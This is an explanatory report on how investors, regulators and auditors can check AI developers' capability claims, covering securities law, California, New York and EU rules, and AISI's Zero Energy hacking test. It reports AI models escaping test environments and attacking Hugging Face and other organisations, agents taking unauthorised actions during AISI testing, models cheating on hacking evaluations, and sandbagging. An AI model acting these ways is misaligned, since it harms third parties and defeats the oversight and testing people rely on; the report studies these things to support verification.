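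American law covers some of the people who might trade early on a finding. A reviewer who promises confidentiality and then trades shares on the finding would probably be committing fraud against the developer. Someone who overhears the news at a workshop usually has no duty of confidentiality. A separate rule, Regulation FD, stops listed companies from giving important news to selected investors or analysts unless the recipients agree to keep it confidential. It is not designed for briefings to cryptographers or officials.

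Secrecy also makes rumours more valuable. Traders could dismiss most stories about broken encryption until 2 December, when the agencies confirmed that AI companies had found something. After that, a stranger's claim to know what it was became harder to ignore. Shkreli, who runs a financial information service, published his post two days later. There is no public evidence that he profited from the fall.

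Developers can reduce these problems by briefing few people, asking them to agree not to trade, and setting a publication date in advance. Anthropic released its lattice papers at 6:01 p.m. in New York, two hours after the main American stock exchanges closed, which gave shareholders a night to read them. Bitcoin holders didn't have that time before trading resumed, because Bitcoin trades around the clock.

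### Penalties for false claims

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, has punished several companies for "AI washing", or falsely claiming to use AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought similar cases on behalf of consumers.

| Case | What the company claimed | What investigators alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have the AI abilities it described | $225,000 penalty |
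| Global Predictions, SEC, March 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, SEC, January 2025 | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders, and early versions used another company's technology | An order to stop breaking the law, but no fine |
| Nate, SEC and federal prosecutors, April 2025 | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand | Civil and criminal charges against its founder, Albert Saniger |
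| Workado, FTC, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | An order not to make such claims without evidence |

All five companies had described products that already existed, so investigators could check the claims by counting how many orders people handled or running a detector on sample text. Investors had put more than $40 million into Nate, and prosecutors alleged that the share of purchases it completed automatically was effectively zero.

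A claim about an unreleased model is much harder to prosecute. Under the main American law against securities fraud, the SEC must show that a statement was false or misleading, that it mattered to investors, and that the speaker knew it was wrong or was reckless. OpenAI's warning that Astra "might" have critical hacking abilities would have been hard to prove false even if the model had turned out to be mediocre, because only the company had the test results and experts could disagree about what they meant.

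An honest mistake is not fraud, and Kevin Weil said the wrong announcement about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems came from a misunderstanding. Saying nothing is usually even safer legally, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors cannot sue under the main securities fraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes another statement misleading.

Investors can also sue over promises about future products. In June 2025 Apple shareholders sued, alleging that the company had overstated how soon it could add advanced AI to its Siri assistant. In private lawsuits like this one, listed companies have some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. The protection does not apply to SEC cases or to statements made in an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public.

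Investors have reason to give precise claims more weight than dramatic but vague ones, because exact figures are easier to challenge and so expose a developer to more legal risk. For example, if Anthropic invented the number of flaws it had reported to software maintainers, an investigator could ask for the reports.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They closed at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

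Before such a sale, a company has to file an S-1, a document describing its business, finances and important risks. It must also include any other important facts needed to keep those descriptions from being misleading. No rule specifically requires an AI developer to publish test scores or list its unreleased models. But if the S-1 contains an important falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them, so exaggerating there is riskier than exaggerating in a blog post.

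Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 in its own, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In a passage quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, the company acknowledges that it has limited ability to measure how fast its capabilities are advancing, including any acceleration due to unreleased models. Anthropic also told investors that it could not guarantee it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Investors should remember both admissions when they read the company's more confident announcements.

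Long lists of risks are weak evidence by themselves, since companies include them partly to protect against lawsuits. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a University of Florida expert on public offerings, told CBS News that such lists are common. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz argues that the company played down the danger of its technology to sound like a normal business. The filing also contains an ambitious claim about capability. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails.

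Describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if the event has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook on this ground. Facebook had warned that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew of a case. An AI developer that warns its models "could" discover dangerous weaknesses may face the same objection if the models have already done so.

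Anthropic sent its lattice drafts to reviewers three days before its shares began trading. It has not said exactly when it found the weaknesses it is withholding, so outsiders cannot tell whether it knew of them when it sold the shares. Even if it did, the law required disclosure only if the findings mattered enough to investors that omitting them made the filing misleading. The findings might have raised the company's value by showing what its models could do, or lowered it by making strict regulation more likely.

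The listing also gives staff a more direct interest in how the public reads capability claims. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a listing is unlikely before 2027. OpenAI can keep the draft private while SEC staff review it, but must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

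## How regulators check capability claims

Securities regulators usually punish false claims after investors have lost money. Officials responsible for public safety need to know sooner whether a model can do what its developer says, and whether it can do things the developer has not mentioned. To find out, they can require the developer to report its findings, demand the evidence behind the report, or test the model themselves. Seeing the evidence lets officials vouch for a finding that the public cannot examine, and testing lets them investigate questions the developer never asked. The table shows who held each of these powers in early December 2026.

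| Authority | Require a report | See the evidence | Test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | No express power | No |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | No power in force yet | No power in force yet |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, since August 2026 |
| US federal government | No general power | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| United Kingdom | No general power | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |

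Voluntary access to a model can come sooner than access required by law. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview and still could not use the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no legal power to demand a model, had already tested it. But when access is voluntary, the developer influences who gets it. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in April that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had Mythos Preview, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, did not.

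### California, New York and Congress

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the state's main AI safety law and took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers have to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks. Whenever they release a model, they also have to publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can publish this information in a system card.

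SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer therefore has to summarise what it found about dangerous hacking, but the law does not require it to support a claim that its model proved a theorem or doubled its programmers' output.

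Developers may remove information where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, so that readers at least know something is missing. They must also keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. The ban extends beyond official reports and released models, so it would apply to a blog post about an unreleased model. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, only large developers face a fine, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. A company of Anthropic's size would probably worry more about the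 publicity than the fine.

The public learns much less about an unreleased model. A developer must publish its report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to someone outside the company for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview when it gave the model to its Project Glasswing partners, because they used it to find flaws in their own software. If a model stays inside the company, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

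The law does not expressly let officials demand the tests behind a report or try the model themselves. If the attorney general sued, a court could order the company to produce documents, and the five-year rule means the full versions should still exist. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can also give the attorney general evidence of a serious danger or a violation, and the law protects them from retaliation.

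New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the amended law requires the same published procedures and transparency reports as California's law.

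The main difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law firm Davis Polk notes that the office will share enforcement with the state's attorney general. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written before Hochul signed the amendment, also says large developers must file a statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Officials would then know which companies are working on frontier models before any model is released, though not necessarily what the models can do.

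Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

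### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate general-purpose models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories give the AI Office a full report on each of their most powerful models when they put it on the European market, and publish a shorter version where this would help reduce risks. Charnock and colleagues quote a requirement that the full report describe how the developer has used and expects to use the model, including in building and evaluating other models. Officials may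 therefore learn about internal uses that a system card leaves out, but only once the model is on the market.

This arrangement suits dual-use evidence, because a developer can give officials details that would be dangerous to publish. It protects the public only if the officials read the reports critically. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office used some of these to ask developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models on the market. The office sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate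 the model itself.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but the Commission and some lawyers disagree about how far this exemption extends. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude attacked three organisations after a configuration error at Irregular, a testing contractor, left it connected to the internet. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that it had their replies by 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month, or possibly in January.

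Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, so it does not apply to tests that go wrong. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

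Both positions have a weakness. If the lawyers are right, the word "development" in Article 55 has little effect before a model goes on sale, which is when most development happens. If the official is right, whether the law covers a test depends on the test's result, which a company cannot know when it starts. The exemption would not apply to a model already on sale in Europe, but even on the official's reading, the rules do not cover a model that never leaves the laboratory. The AI Office therefore cannot count on being able to test an unreleased model when its developer makes a striking claim about it.

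### The Zero Energy test

AISI tested one such claim in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had confirmed its August warning in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how GPT-6 Astra and its successor did against AISI's hardest simulated company network.

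The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and has separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's earlier network was small and weakly defended, and in April AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts. Zero Energy is better defended and has no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

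Each model had to take control of the research section without human help or internet access. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked the latest security updates. Unlike most real networks, this one had no cloud services, real users or old equipment.

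| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault cut short one other GPT-6 Astra run, but a setup error was a more important problem. AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explains that the error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but weaker evidence that they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded and it did not.

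AISI said the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. A model qualifies for that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against protected targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion, but it was a single simulated network without active defenders, and the models did not have to start the attack from the beginning.

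Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more relevant to the first, because it used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category. The two sets of tests make OpenAI's rating plausible, although neither shows that the model fully meets the definition. A high rating advertises Astra but also obliges OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, so the company had reasons both to give it and to avoid it. AISI had no product to sell, so its support is stronger evidence than another test by OpenAI would be.

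In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. Haigh still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. AISI estimates that models anyone can download trail the best by four to six months, so Haigh expects them to reach similar abilities during 2027.

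### Why a failed test proves less than a success

AISI thinks the Astra models can probably do more than it measured. A capability test usually gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because several things can keep the model from doing its best.

As with benchmarks, poor prompts, unsuitable tools or too little time can lower a model's test results. AISI has found that giving AI agents more computing power changes their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A company or criminal with more money than the testers may therefore get better results from the same model.

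Some models may perform below their ability when tested. An open refusal is easy to notice, but a model might also make deliberate mistakes that look like real ones, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester who sees only a wrong answer cannot tell whether the model was unable to do the task or got it wrong on purpose. AISI has evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

Tests can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model can break into a certain network once in every 100 attempts. It has a 90% chance of failing ten tests in a row, after which the testers may conclude that it cannot break in. An attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000.

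GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are much more informative. If its true success rate in those conditions were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times.

A model's success on a test can still mislead if the model cheated or, as with Zero Energy, started with an advantage. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers need to read the record of what the model did. Showing that a model has at least a certain level of ability also doesn't establish a minimum level of harm, because safeguards and human defenders would stop some attacks outside the laboratory.

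Regulators often have to check claims that a model is weak, such as a claim that it falls below a danger threshold. One sound test can refute such a claim, but no single test can establish it. To convince officials, a developer should show how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well, including whether they gave it extra training for the task.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

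Even a good test provides little information about how a company uses its models internally or whether its published reports are complete. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, suggested ways for developers to make claims that outsiders could verify, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find faults, and shared records of incidents. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues develop the idea of third-party audits into a detailed plan.

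Under one proposal, independent experts would use confidential information to verify AI developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. The proposal covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computers, its decision-making and its unreleased models. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

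| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly assess particular systems | The best current practice, recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
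| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might inspect a model's internal workings, its training process and the company's records, and interview staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could read documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or receive a summary written by an AI. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter one. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions no longer held, since a new version of a model can make an audit out of date within days.

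With this kind of access, auditors could also check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive. But the audits feasible today are better at catching careless or exaggerated claims, and could not rule out a determined deception. Several people behind the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI, so they have a stake in more auditing, but they also know from experience what companies withhold.

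Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what a developer should report about its internal models. Charnock and colleagues suggest questions under four headings:

| Subject | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models score on tests of AI research skill, how they are related to public models, and where they are much stronger |
| Use | Which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
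| Safeguards | How staff monitor the models, and whether they have tried to train or prompt a model to fool the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and how it would respond to worrying behaviour |

The questions about use deserve the most attention. A test score indicates what an internal model could do, but a regulator also needs to know whether the model works for minutes or days before anyone checks the results, because this affects how much damage a mistake could do. The answers could embarrass the developer, and Charnock and colleagues admit that publishing only summaries would not remove this risk, since regulators might still object to what they saw. But they argue that a developer is better off finding out about a dangerous practice before it causes an incident.

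Outsiders with this kind of access have already found problems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers unpublished versions of their models. The testers found ways around the safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards.

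### Objections to outside access

Developers worry that reports and audits will expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers under carefully controlled terms. AI companies could do the same. A developer can also use trade secrets as an excuse to hide poor results, so an auditor or regulator should see the unredacted version of a report. SB 53 requires developers to keep that version but gives nobody a routine right to read it.

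Leaks from government are a more serious concern, particularly for dual-use findings. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would secure a powerful model if it got access, its spokesperson gave no details. The proposed clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities would face the same problem on a larger scale. Officials can reduce the risk by testing a model on the developer's computers and reading sensitive documents there, so they never hold a copy. California already restricts reports on internal use to staff who need to see them.

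Testing has dangers of its own. During a routine evaluation of hacking ability at AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and has since tightened its security. It is fair to expect any institution with the power to test models to meet safety standards at least as strict as those it asks of developers.

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. These rules would help,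 but a company could still reward a friendly auditor by hiring it again, so the paper also calls for other ways of paying auditors. Government testers don't depend on developers for income, but as long as developers give them access voluntarily, they too have a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

The shortage of skilled staff is the hardest objection to answer. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the new industry time to grow, according to another California Assembly analysis. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors, letting small firms combine their expertise, and automating checks where possible. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is making AISI's expertise available to other countries. Even so, AISI's specialists needed five months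 to build Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra completed on its first attempt. Because testers are scarce, regulators should have them first check claims that could change a decision, such as whether a model is safe to release.
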